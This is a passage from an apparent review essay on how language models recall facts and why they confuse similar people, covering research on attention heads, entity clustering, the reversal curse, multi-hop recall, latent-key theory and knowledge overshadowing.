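Later studies have mostly kept this outline but revised the details. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that blocking early MLPs clearly impaired recall in most GPT-family models and in Llama 3.1-8B, while early attention played the central role in Llama 3.2-3B and most Qwen models. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers a name must pass through for the model to recall a given attribute. These layers were often few, with gaps between them, and different facts could share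 a layer. Together, the results suggest that enrichment takes several steps and shouldn't be assigned to one kind of component.

### How separate contributions add up to an answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that the heads at the final position extract more than the requested attribute, so a recalled fact may not always decide the answer. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and a small handwritten set of facts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits. They split each head's direct contribution to the logits by source token and found three kinds of head.

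*Subject heads* attend to the name and raise the logits of the subject's attributes. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", these might include "Rome" as well as "Italy". *Relation heads* attend to the relation and raise many answers of the right type, such as "Italy" and "Spain", with almost no regard to the subject. *Mixed heads* do both. The MLPs at the final position also raise many answers of the right type. Ignoring a rescaling step, the logit of a candidate answer $y$ is then roughly

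$$\text{logit}(y) \approx S(y) + R(y) + M(y) + P(y)$$

where the four terms are the totals from subject heads, relation heads, mixed heads and MLPs. "Italy" wins because both the subject and the relation support it. Most of the individual contributions would not be enough to produce the right answer alone.

The subject heads matter most for conflation, because they respond to the name even when the kind of attribute they retrieve is irrelevant. In the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the logit of "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring, and it is usually harmless. In this example, nothing else in the prompt supports "basketball" as the answer. Misfiring could do harm if the irrelevant attribute were also the right type of answer, in this case a country.

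The Scientist QA question about a physicist who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics has two candidates, Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, who both fit the rest of the description. The numbers below are invented to show how each part of the prompt could contribute to the two names' logits.

| Source of the contribution | Einstein | Witten |
|---|---|---|
| The request for one of two physicists' names | 4.0 | 4.0 |
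| "Theoretical physicist and mathematician" | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| The Gibbs Lectureship | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Foreign Member of the Royal Society | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "Nobel Prize in Physics", regardless of "never" | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| "Never received", combined with each man's record | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **10.5** | **9.5** |

The last contribution correctly reflects the distinguishing fact and favours Witten by 2.5. The others together favour Einstein by 3.5, leaving a net difference of 1.0 in Einstein's favour. The odds are therefore $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, and the model answers "Einstein" about 73% of the time. In the check question "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?", the competing answers are "yes" and "no". Without the clues about lectures and the Royal Society, the same stored fact can easily decide the answer.

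The fifth contribution resembles a misfire, because a component responds to the name of the prize regardless of the negation. Without it, Einstein's total would be 8.0 and Witten's would be higher. Chughtai and colleagues did not test cases like this. Their prompts had one subject, one relation and no negation, and the answer was an attribute rather than a choice between two people. The example only shows that adding up contributions can produce a wrong answer even when the model recalls the right fact. The contributions may be unbalanced because the training text links some clues and names more often than others.

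Effects also add up when a model must choose among several facts about the same subject, as in questions whose right answer depends on the year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied such questions in four open models and found two routes by which the year affects the answer. In one, the year changes the representation of the subject before the attention heads read it. In the other, the final position reads the year directly, and MLPs there turn it into a preference for the answer that fits that year. The effects of the two routes add up, and most questions use both. A condition in the prompt can thus influence the choice without fully controlling it, although these questions involved choosing between facts about one subject rather than between two people.

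### How one vector can hold many attributes

Enrichment puts many attributes into a single vector. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a model retrieves one of them. In this account, the subject's vector contains its attributes, and a small MLP selects the one that the relation specifies. In older accounts, the weights work like a lookup table that stores each subject–attribute pair, and the table grows in proportion to the number of facts.

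In their simplest construction, the vector for subject $x$ is a stack of blocks, one for each of $R$ relations:

$$s_x = [\,a_1(x),\; a_2(x),\; \ldots,\; a_R(x)\,]$$

Block $a_1(x)$ might encode the person's birthplace and $a_2(x)$ their occupation. Given the relation "occupation", the MLP passes on the second block and suppresses the rest. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the vector needs dimensions proportional to $R \log N$, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions per relation. Attention can also select the block, with one head per relation, which is closer to the heads that Geva and colleagues described.

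Ravfogel and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training produces this solution by training one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the networks memorised every fact with 128-dimensional vectors. When the subject vectors stayed fixed at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, the networks needed at least 512 dimensions.

Two interventions support the selection mechanism in these small networks. First, changing the part of a subject's vector that encoded one attribute changed the answer for that relation but had little effect on the answers for other relations. Second, the researchers froze the trained network, invented new random facts and calculated subject vectors to encode them. The network answered many questions about the new facts with no further training, so the MLP had learned how to select an attribute, not just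 the facts it was trained on.

When the network had only 48 dimensions for 16 relations, its accuracy fell to 59%. In 84% of the errors, it gave another attribute of the right subject, like answering a question about someone's birthplace with their occupation. Only 2.7% of the errors were conflations, in which it gave the requested attribute of one of the ten most similar subjects, but this is more than ten times the rate expected by chance.

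These proportions probably underestimate conflation between similar people. The attributes were random, so no two subjects resembled each other as two theoretical physicists do. In the stacked construction, if two people share $k$ of $R$ attributes and the blocks have equal length, the cosine similarity of their vectors is about $k/R$. Two scientists who share 14 of 16 attributes would have a similarity of about 0.88 and would differ in only two blocks. The model can still distinguish them when it selects one of those two blocks. But a process that compares a whole description with each person's whole vector would score the two almost equally. If real models store people in this way, they could easily answer a direct question about one attribute and still have difficulty choosing between two people.

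The evidence that real models select attributes as the small networks do is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to read attributes from the last token of a subject's name in five open models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. On a standard set of Wikipedia facts, restricted to those the models knew, the probe's first choice was correct for 53–55% of facts in the three models tested on this set, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. The probes worked best about three quarters of the way through the network, which fits layer-by-layer enrichment.

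### Do models keep similar entities apart?

All of this assumes that the model's representation of a name identifies the right entity. That is hard because one name can refer to several entities, as "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle Obama, and one entity can have several names, like the rugby team called both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested both problems in GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using about 160,000 sentences that mention people, places, organisations and other entities.

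Sakata and colleagues repeated each sentence and took the name's vector from the second mention, so that the vector could reflect the whole sentence. They then measured whether mentions of the same entity formed a cluster separate from those of other entities. Their score is 1.0 for perfect clusters and falls as mentions of different entities mix.

When one name could refer to several entities, the models scored about 0.8–0.9 across levels of ambiguity. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. The model's representations of the country of Georgia and the US state started out mixed together and were clearly separate by layer 8. When one entity had several names, the scores were lower, at 0.66–0.8. They dropped further for pairs of names with almost no letters in common, such as "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", two names for the same basketball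 team.

These models therefore separate most entities early in the network, though not perfectly. The scores may somewhat overstate the separation, because Sakata and colleagues first compressed the vectors to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the entity labels to find the directions that separate entities best. The vectors do contain this separation, but later layers may not rely on those directions.

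Two further tests both showed a limited effect on answers. In the first, Llama 2 7B completed sentences about when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters. The model gave its most common answer 71% of the time for organisations whose various names were similar, compared with 39% for those whose names were very different. Each group had only 20 organisations, and the model may simply have seen some of the names less often.

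In the second test, the researchers took the vector for a mention of San Diego, for example, patched it into a prompt, and asked Llama 2 13B whether the mention referred to San Diego or San Francisco. The model was correct about 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the correlation between an entity's cluster score and the model's accuracy was only about 0.18, so poor separation can explain only a small part of the difference in accuracy between entities.

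The evidence from a more recent commercial model, GPT-5.1, is behavioural. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, extracted 38.4 million statements from it by asking for facts about one entity, then about the entities in its answers, and so on. Earlier projects of this kind identified entities by name alone, so facts about the city of Munich and the film *Munich* ended up in one record. The collection method caused that mixing, so it doesn't show whether the model itself confuses the two.

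The new method attaches a short description to each entity and includes it whenever it asks the model for more facts. Each time a name comes up, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, compares it with existing entries and decides whether it refers to one of them. In a manual check, 98 of 100 matches between a mention and an existing entry with the same name were correct. All 100 sampled pairs that GPT-5-mini had kept apart were different entities. The collection correctly holds 309 separate entries called "Faculty of Law".

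One of the two wrong matches is a clear conflation. GPT-5.1 had stated that Eleonora Gonzaga influenced Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. That Eleonora was his mother, who died in 1550. GPT-5-mini matched her to a later Eleonora Gonzaga, who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. The low error rate does not show that people who share a name are always easy to tell apart, since many names in a random sample have only one well-known bearer.

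Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski also state that language models have no native representation of entities, because they learn from names and not from fixed identifiers. The clusters that Sakata and colleagues found suggest that this is too strong, since models do build representations that separate entities, although they have to build them from context each time a name appears. In Scientist QA, most of the difficulty probably lies in recalling the fact that separates two scientists, or in giving that fact enough weight. A model is unlikely to mistake "Albert Einstein" for "Edward Witten", because they are full names with no words in common.

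### Why recall can work in only one direction

Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the three-step account partly explains the reversal curse, in which models do worse on reversed questions, though they describe their evidence for this as indirect. Suppose the training text contains "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone". To predict "Mary Stone", the network has to add her name to the attributes at "Tom Smith" and learn to extract it. Nothing in this task requires it to add "Tom Smith" to the attributes at "Mary Stone".

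Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, go further and ask why a network trained on many facts in both directions doesn't learn the general rule. In cognitive science, the binding problem is how a network combines scattered pieces of information into one item. Wang and Sun argue that transformers fail to connect "Mary Stone" as a name in the input with "Mary Stone" as a name they predict. The first representation forms in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers, so the network stores knowledge about her in two separate places.

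The test used small transformers trained on invented facts. Half the relations were inverses of the other half, like "wife" and "husband". For one group of entities, the training data included every fact in both directions. For a second group, it included each fact in only one direction, and the networks had to infer the other.

Standard transformers learned to reverse facts well when each entity had its own single learned vector, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. (This score is 1.0 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.) But when each entity had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, the same kind of network got 0.0% of the reversed questions right.

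Wang and Sun identify a second problem that bears directly on similar entities. The network does not store a person's representation in one place that it can update separately. It computes the representation from the name, using weights that other names share, so learning about one person also changes the representations of others. Let $a$ and $b$ be two people's representations, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ list how strongly each neuron in the preceding MLP responds to their names. If both people appear in one training step with learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$, the change to $a$ is

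$$\Delta a = -\eta\left(\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} + (\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\right)$$

The first term is the correction for $a$, and the second is the correction for $b$, which also affects $a$. If $\alpha = (1,1,0)$ and $\beta = (0,1,1)$, then $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 = 2$ and $\alpha\cdot\beta = 1$, so the correction for $b$ affects $a$ with half the weight of $a$'s own correction. If the two names activate no neurons in common, the second term is zero.

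To test this, the researchers first had to deal with the split between names the network reads and names it predicts, so they trained the network to predict an entity's internal representation instead of its name. It then began to learn reversal. They also varied how many entities shared each first name and surname. More sharing severely reduced performance, which in deeper networks could fall almost to zero when 20 entities shared each name. Widening the network helped only a little, while replacing one MLP with a "memory layer", which in effect gives each name its own storage slot, helped much more.

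These results make interference between similar names a plausible cause of conflation, but Wang and Sun tested whether networks learned to reverse facts, not whether they gave one person's attributes to another. Their networks were small and trained only on synthetic data. The redesigned network relied on the researchers knowing in advance where each entity's representation would form, so the design can't be applied to a large language model without further work.

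One-way links are compatible with the WikiProfile results, where reversed questions were no harder than direct ones once the model could choose from four answers. Suppose the article states where a band first played, and the reversed question names the club and lists four bands. The model can recall a club for each band, in the direction that the article uses, and choose the band whose club matches, so it doesn't need a link from club to band. The same applies to Scientist QA. In both cases, the model must also compare what it recalls with the question, which takes at least one more step.

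### When the first fact arrives too late

Within a single pass through the network, later steps have to happen in later layers. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how this limits a model's ability to answer questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall that his spouse is Yoko Ono. They tested six open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 202 to 595 questions where the model could recall both facts separately but got the combined question wrong.

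To find out when a model identifies "John Lennon", the researchers took the vector at the last token of "Imagine" and patched it into a different prompt, which made the model describe the entity the vector represented. They recovered the intermediate person, place or thing in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right, and mostly from early layers. When the models answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token of the prompt later, usually in the middle or upper layers.

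This order limits the layers left for the second step, so the layers that could recall Lennon's spouse may already have run by the time "Lennon" becomes available. The timing fits this explanation in some models. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. It appeared later in failures in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and slightly earlier in the other two.

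Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with *back-patching*. They recorded the residual stream at a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the network continue from there. This lets the model process the later state with its earlier layers, without any new information. Back-patching corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

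Those percentages are an upper limit on what back-patching could repair. A question counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a network with 32 layers has 496 combinations. Some successes may therefore be due to chance, and nobody could pick the right combination without already knowing the answer. Even so, the results show that in many of these failures the model contains the facts and the means to combine them.

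Late recall is probably not the whole explanation for failures on two-step questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier studies found that higher layers often don't use the intermediate entity even after the model has retrieved it correctly. Models can also struggle to combine facts that are given in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for a birth year. The models scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the year directly. When they had to combine two statements without writing out intermediate steps, most stayed near the 33% expected from guessing, and the best reached about 50%.

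Writing out the intermediate answer helps because the model no longer has to find both facts in one pass through its layers. Once it has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text, and the model can use every layer again to enrich it and extract "Yoko Ono". Ravfogel and colleagues found the same benefit in their one-layer networks. Networks trained to write each intermediate answer were almost perfect on chains of four facts with 16 relations, while those that had to answer directly got much worse as the chains grew longer.

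This could be one reason more thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek on Scientist QA. However, none of these studies has traced, layer by layer, how a model chooses between two similar people to see whether the distinguishing fact arrives too late.

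## Why can a common association outweigh the fact that rules it out?

Even when a model recalls the distinguishing fact in time, that fact is only one influence on the answer. In the Clapton question, the mention of Warner Bros. Records is another. Hu and colleagues developed a probability model of how such influences compete, and Tong and colleagues simplified and tested it. The theory covers which answer a network prefers, but not which heads or MLPs produce that preference.

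### The latent-key model

In this theory, a *key* is a learned association that a prompt can activate and that leads to one particular answer. The Clapton question activates at least two keys. One is Clapton's link to the label ($k_w$), which leads to the wrong answer, and the other is the association that leads to Stewart ($k_r$). They are "latent" because researchers infer them from answers and can't observe them directly. The probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ is an average over the keys, weighted by how strongly the question activates each one:

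$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,k)$$

The theory concerns cases where the model has the knowledge it needs, so each key leads almost certainly to its own answer. The odds between the two answers then match the odds between the two keys, which Bayes' rule splits into two ratios:

$$\frac{P(\text{Stewart}\mid x)}{P(\text{Clapton}\mid x)}\;\propto\;\frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)}\times\frac{P(x\mid k_r)}{P(x\mid k_w)}$$

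The first ratio compares the keys' prior strengths, $\pi(k)$, which is how common each association is in the training text. The second compares how well each key fits the question, measured by how often wording like the question's appears with that key in the training text.

Some invented numbers show how the right clue can lose. Suppose Clapton's key is three times as common as Stewart's, so the first ratio is 1/3. Suppose also that the two clues in the question act independently. The label fits Clapton's key four times as well (a factor of 1/4), and the statement about the All-Stars fits Stewart's key six times as well (a factor of 6). The odds for Stewart are then

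$$\tfrac13\times\tfrac14\times 6=\tfrac12,$$

so the model answers "Clapton" two thirds of the time. The statement about the All-Stars is the strongest single influence, but the other two together favour Clapton by a factor of 12. Without the label, the odds would be 2 to 1 for Stewart.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with the same form as the sum of contributions to each name's logit. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar sum, in which every fragment of the prompt raises or lowers the log-probability of an answer. One example uses OLMo-7B, an open model with public training text. Adding the statement that a singer "never watched the Lion King" made the model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film. Mentioning the film strengthened the association even though the statement denied a connection with it.

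The sum is exact only if the fragments act independently, and they don't always. In about 9% of the keyword pairs that Tong and colleagues examined, the keywords were redundant, meaning their joint effect was clearly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

### What the theory assumes

Bayes' rule alone doesn't connect the odds to training frequencies, so Tong and colleagues assume that the fit between question and key follows how often the two occur together in the training text, and that the rest of the prompt favours neither key.

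The original version by Hu and colleagues is stricter. They pair each key with a *task*, the relation that the model retrieves in response to it, and assume that nothing in the prompt changes the relative weight of the two candidates. They call the wrong pair a shortcut if it is more frequent in training than the correct pair. Their main theorem states that the wrong answer is then at least about as likely as the correct one:

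$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})}\;\gtrsim\;F\times C\;\gtrsim\;1$$

$F$ is the shortcut's frequency in training divided by that of the correct pair. $C$ is the probability that the shortcut leads to its answer divided by the probability that the correct pair leads to its answer. The result follows almost directly from the premises. $F$ exceeds one by the definition of a shortcut, and $C$ is at least one because Hu and colleagues assume that the shortcut leads to its answer at least as reliably as the correct pair does. The shortcut must therefore outweigh the correct pair if the prompt can't shift the balance between them.

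Taken literally, this assumption would make the distinguishing fact irrelevant whenever a shortcut exists. Hu and colleagues expect it to hold mainly when the two keys rarely appeared together in training. If the keys often appeared together, the model may have learned which one matters in a given context, and can then use the prompt to pick the right one.

They also give a weaker version of the theorem, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any path by at most $B$. At best, the prompt divides the shortcut's weight by $B$ and multiplies the correct path's weight by $B$, which improves the correct path's relative weight by a factor of $B^2$. So the shortcut always keeps more weight if its advantage in training exceeds $B^2$. For example, a shortcut with an advantage of 10 keeps more weight when $B=3$, because $3^2=9$, but the prompt could overcome it when $B=4$, because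 $4^2=16$. Nobody has measured $B$ for a real model, so the theorem describes when this kind of error would occur but can't predict how often it does.

The theory also applies when there is no biographical fact to recall. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances go with walking in the training text. On 500 everyday questions of this type, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) collects further traps, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The models surely know that a car wash requires a car, so they are probably not making these errors because they failed to recall an obscure fact.

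### Three tests of the theory

Tong and colleagues first tested whether single keywords control the choice between two names. They used 1,084 Scientist QA questions for which Llama 3.1 8B had shown knowledge of the relevant facts, though it still answered 461 of them wrong. They replaced the input vectors of words naming an award, a place of education, a field, an occupation or a post with an average vector, which removes the keyword's information but leaves the rest of the question unchanged.

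The model's preference is measured as the difference between the two names' log-probabilities per token. Blanking a keyword shifted this preference by 0.45 on average in questions the model got wrong and by 0.50 in questions it got right. A shift of 0.45 changes the ratio between the names' per-token probabilities by a factor of about 1.6. Blanking other words of the same length had almost no average effect (0.04 and 0.00). Education keywords had the largest effect and occupations the smallest.

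The second test checked whether the model links each keyword to one of the two people, since a keyword might have a large effect just because it is informative in general. Tong and colleagues asked the model to describe each scientist's awards, education and so on, 20 times per person and keyword, and counted how often the exact keyword appeared. For questions the model had got wrong, the keyword appeared in 41% of descriptions of the person whose profile supplied it and 8% of descriptions of the other person. For questions it had got right, the figures were 39% and 7%.

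Tong and colleagues conclude that an attribute two people share can still be more closely tied to one of them. But they chose keywords that distinguish one profile from the other, so many may not be shared. Award keywords appeared in 49% of the descriptions of one scientist and 0.4% of the descriptions of the other, which is what we would expect if only one of them had won the award. Scientific fields are a fairer test, since the model often mentioned the same field for both people. In the questions the model answered wrongly, field keywords appeared in 52% of the descriptions of one scientist and 33% of the descriptions of the other. The model still tied fields more closely to one person, but the difference is much smaller than the overall average suggests.

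Neither test shows where these links come from, so in the third, Tong and colleagues changed the training data. They invented 50 pairs of people and trained three small open models further on 40 sentences about each person. One institution appeared in two of the sentences about the first person and in up to 28 of those about the second. Another institution had the opposite pattern. They varied this imbalance with a dose $d$, from 0 (both institutions appear equally often with both people) to 1 (each institution appears in 28 sentences about one person and two about the other).

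The models then chose between the two people, with both biographies in the prompt. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it gave no reason to choose either person. The question had two versions, one mentioning the institution that training had linked to the wrong person and the other mentioning the institution linked to the right person. The table gives the difference in preference for the wrong person between the two versions, averaged over three training runs.

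| Model | $d=0$ | $d=0.25$ | $d=0.5$ | $d=0.75$ | $d=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 |

The effect grew with the dose in every model, and the fitted slope was positive in all nine runs. Since the researchers set the frequencies themselves, this is the best evidence that frequency causes the preference. But at full dose, the ratio between the names' per-token probabilities changed by a factor of about 1.8 in Ministral and only 1.07 in Llama. The researchers also measured a shift in preference rather than counting wrong answers, and they produced it by briefly training the last four layers further, not through a model's original training.

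In this experiment, Tong and colleagues varied how often each invented person appeared with each institution. They treat it as a test of prior strength, but every person appeared in the same number of sentences, so the models had no more famous candidate to prefer. A specific pairing can therefore sway the choice even when both people are equally familiar.

### Strong associations also lead to right answers

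In the first two tests, keywords influenced right answers about as much as wrong ones, and the model linked them to one person about as strongly in both cases. A strong association therefore does not cause an error by itself. The answer depends on which candidate each clue supports and how the clues add up.

Tong and colleagues took up to six clues from each question, including words such as "not" and "never", and blanked out every possible combination. They counted two clues as competing if each had a clear effect (more than 0.1) and the effects favoured different people. On average, 19.3% of the pairs competed in wrongly answered questions, compared with 13.7% in correctly answered ones. This difference of about 5.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 8.7) is modest, but it remained with both a stricter and a looser threshold. Many correct answers also involve competing clues.

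In one of the wrong answers, the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" made Llama favour Peter Higgs over Stephen Hawking, the correct answer. The preference for Higgs was 0.67 with the phrase, and without it the model preferred Hawking by 0.33.

Tong and colleagues then checked whether blanking out clues changes the names the model writes. They took 91 wrongly answered questions with strongly competing clues and sampled ten new answers under each condition. For comparison, they blanked out unrelated words of matching length.

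| Clue blanked out | Right answers | Right answers with unrelated words blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | – |
| The clue supporting the wrong person | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| The clue supporting the right person | 15.4% | 32.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 27.7% |

This result helps separate outweighing from failed recall. Removing the evidence for the right person cut right answers from 37.9% to 15.4%, whereas it would have changed little if the model had not been using that evidence. Removing a distracting clue is a weaker test, because it might correct an answer just by unblocking recall. In these questions, the evidence for the right person was already affecting the answer but was outweighed by something stronger. That evidence may not have been the distinguishing fact, since other clues can also favour the right person. The researchers also chose these questions because their clues competed.

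Even with no clue removed, the model gave the right answer 38% of the time when it tried again, so in many of the original errors the right and wrong answers had fairly similar odds. Of all Llama's errors on questions where it knew the facts, Tong and colleagues classed 57% as persistent and 26% as unstable. Both fit the theory, since odds that strongly favor the wrong answer would produce it repeatedly, while nearly even odds would produce a mixture of answers.

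All these interventions act on the words of the prompt. They identify which words matter, but blanking out a word changes everything the network computes from it. So they don't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to a key, or at which layer one association overtakes another.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Researchers had already described a related effect called *knowledge overshadowing*, in which common knowledge suppresses less common knowledge that shares some of its wording. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The country determines the answer, and the word "singer" has too little effect.

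Their experiments used groups of facts with shared wording. In one group, the training data gave "Dubai" as the location of five events and "Istanbul" as the location of a sixth. The model overshadows the rarer fact if it answers "Dubai" for the sixth event too. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a relative rate:

$$R=\frac{P(\text{common answer}\mid\text{question about the rare fact})}{P(\text{common answer}\mid\text{question about a common fact})}$$

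If a model answers "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul events, $R$ is 0.5. The researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which let them control the frequencies exactly. $R$ rose with the logarithm of two quantities:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}\qquad\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c}$$

$P$ is the number of examples of the common fact for each example of the rare one, and the remaining symbols are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 thus adds as much overshadowing as going from 50:1 to 100:1. $L$ is the length of the whole prompt relative to the part that distinguishes the two facts. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one of the seven words is "singer", so $L=7$. The curves from random tokens also predicted error rates in models trained further on invented facts in ordinary language, with an average relative error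 of 8.0%. (Predicting 54% when the true rate is 50% would be an error of that size.)

If the law applies to Scientist QA, where a single constraint follows a description that broadly fits both people, longer descriptions should lead to more errors. Zhang and colleagues give an anecdote from a larger model, GPT-4o, that fits this prediction. They asked it how likely a cat was to be alive in Schrödinger's box if it was dead when it went in. The model answered 0% to a one-sentence version and 50% to a longer version in which the cat was also dead.

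Zhang and colleagues compared OLMo-7B's answers with counts from Dolma, its public training corpus. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered "Albert Einstein". The corpus contained 11,365 mentions of the affirmative form and 7,265 of the negated form. When they asked for outstanding black scientists, the model listed several people who were not black. The corpus counts were 120,650 for non-black scientists and 15,204 for black ones. Their table has only five such cases, all failures. A convincing test would also include questions with equally unbalanced counts that the model answers correctly.

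Overshadowing is a broader category than conflation despite knowledge, because it includes errors on facts the model never learned. These experiments did not use check questions to confirm that a model knew the rarer fact, so some of the errors may be plain ignorance. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to suspect this. It tracked overshadowing during training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, again using random tokens. The rate rose to nearly 100%, then fell as the models learned the rare facts. Common facts account for most of the error early in training, so the model learns them first. The rare facts' share of the error then grows, and the model learns them too.

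A third part of the law is that larger models overshadow more, but a comparison between sizes depends on when training stops. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, overshadowing began earlier in larger models but also ended sooner.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, which requires no further training. Their method, called CoDA, removes one word at a time from the prompt $X$ to find a word that the model is neglecting. It then scores each plausible next token $y$ by how much that word raises its probability, where $X'$ is the prompt without the word:

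$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X')$$

In one of the paper's examples, a model names Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, as a famous African researcher in machine learning. Suppose the probability of "Bengio" is 0.30 with the word "African" in the prompt and 0.40 without it. His score is then $\log(0.30/0.40)$, about −0.3. If an African researcher's probabilities are 0.05 with the word and 0.005 without it, that researcher's score is $\log(0.05/0.005)$, about 2.3. The correct answer has the higher score even though its initial probability is lower.

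With Llama 2 7B, CoDA raised accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9% on proverbs that had to end in an unexpected word, from 8.5% to 26.8% on questions about passages in which the original answer had been replaced with another, and from 41.4% to 65.0% on invented facts about the timing of events. These gains required no new training, which suggests that the models often contained usable information about the neglected word. However, none of these tests involves choosing between two similar people. On the Clapton question, the method would help only if it picked the phrase about the All-Stars. Picking "Warner Bros. Records" would amplify the association that causes the error.

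### Do models simply prefer famous names?

A simpler explanation is that models choose whichever name they have seen most often. Ni, Bi and colleagues tested this in *Popular but Wrong* (2025) with questions about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article about the person or place. When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) was wrong, its answer was more popular than the correct one in about 40–70% of cases, depending on the topic.

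The lower end of that range is weak evidence, because errors with no bias toward popular answers would still be more popular than the truth about half the time. The pattern is clear only for basketball, where the models were least accurate. Five open models answered 4–13% of those questions correctly, and 69–79% of their wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. ChatGPT tended to repeat the same well-known cities. On films, it was right 94% of the time, and its wrong answers were usually less popular than the true directors. They had articles in a median of 5 languages, compared with 21 for the true directors.

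In Scientist QA, models chose wrongly less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by the length of their Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of the questions but in only 44.6–57.1% of the errors. Claude at low thinking chose wrongly on 17% of the questions where the wrong candidate was more famous, and on 34% of the others. For DeepSeek's non-reasoning version, the rates were 35% and 41%. The difference was in the same direction in all eight settings. Questions with at least one very famous scientist were also easier, so the Einstein examples illustrate the problem well but are not typical of it.

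These findings are compatible because the two sets of questions present different problems. A model that doesn't know where a player was born has to produce some city, and a large city is a reasonable guess. Scientist QA supplies both names and a fact that excludes one of them. Fame may make the wrong name more attractive, but it also makes that name easier to rule out, because the model is more likely to have stored and to recall the excluding fact if it concerns a famous person. This fits earlier results showing that models recall facts about popular subjects more reliably, and that they choose wrongly more often when they miss the fact excluding the wrong person than when they miss the corresponding fact about the right one.

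Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The published fame figures include questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, so they don't show whether fame still reduces errors when the model answers both check questions correctly.

Errors don't increase with the wrong candidate's fame, as they should if a key's prior strength were just the frequency of a person's name. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a more specific association, between a person and an award, institution or field. The experiment with invented people supports this for three small models. The commercial models' training text is secret, so researchers can't count how often each scientist appears with each clue. Hu and colleagues describe their evidence as "behavioral rather than mechanistic" and do not claim that unbalanced frequencies are the only cause of the errors.

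## Why does recognising an entity not stop a false statement about it?

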